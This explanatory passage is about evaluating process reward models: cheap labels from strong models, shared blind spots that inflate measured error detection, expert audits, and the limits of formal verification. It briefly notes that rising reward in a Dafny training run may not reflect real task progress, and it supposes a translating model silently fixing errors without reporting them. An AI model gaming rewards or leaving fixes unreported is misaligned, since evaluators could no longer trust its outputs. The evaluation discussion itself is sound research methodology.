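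Labels from a strong model are much cheaper. Liu and colleagues list VersaPRM's training data as costing less than $100 to build with a commercial model service. In their test, OpenAI's o3 judged whole solutions correctly 96.5% of the time on MATH500 and 84.5% on OlympiadBench. Newer models are probably better judges, but newer policies may also make subtler errors.

Errors that the labelling model and the PRM both miss are a bigger problem than random mistakes. Suppose a policy writes 100 flawed solutions. The labelling model finds 60 of them and the PRM finds 50, with 45 in common. Measured against the labelling model's labels, the PRM detects 45 of 60 flawed solutions, or 75%, although it detects only half of the full 100.

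To correct for this, experts can check a random sample of the solutions that the labelling model passed. Liu and colleagues suggest using cheap checks for easy cases and reserving experts for uncertain or important ones. That saves money in everyday use, but in an evaluation, experts also need to check some of the cases where the labelling model is confident, because it may make the same mistakes as the PRM with high confidence.

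A formal check avoids shared blind spots because a program tests each inference or piece of code against fixed rules, so the same solution gets the same verdict whoever wrote it. But many policies cannot write formal solutions that pass. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the policy wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose tools check code against a written specification. Its average reward on validation tasks was 0.022 before training and later reached 0.581. The paper cautions that the higher reward does not by itself show progress on the original tasks.

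A formal solution may also fail because the policy made a small mistake in the formal language or left out a detail the checker needed, even when the underlying idea was right. Formal checks are therefore better at confirming correct solutions than at labelling flawed ones. Using them on ordinary written solutions requires translating each step, and a model doing the translation might fix an error without reporting it. The PRM would then be marked wrong for correctly rejecting the original step.
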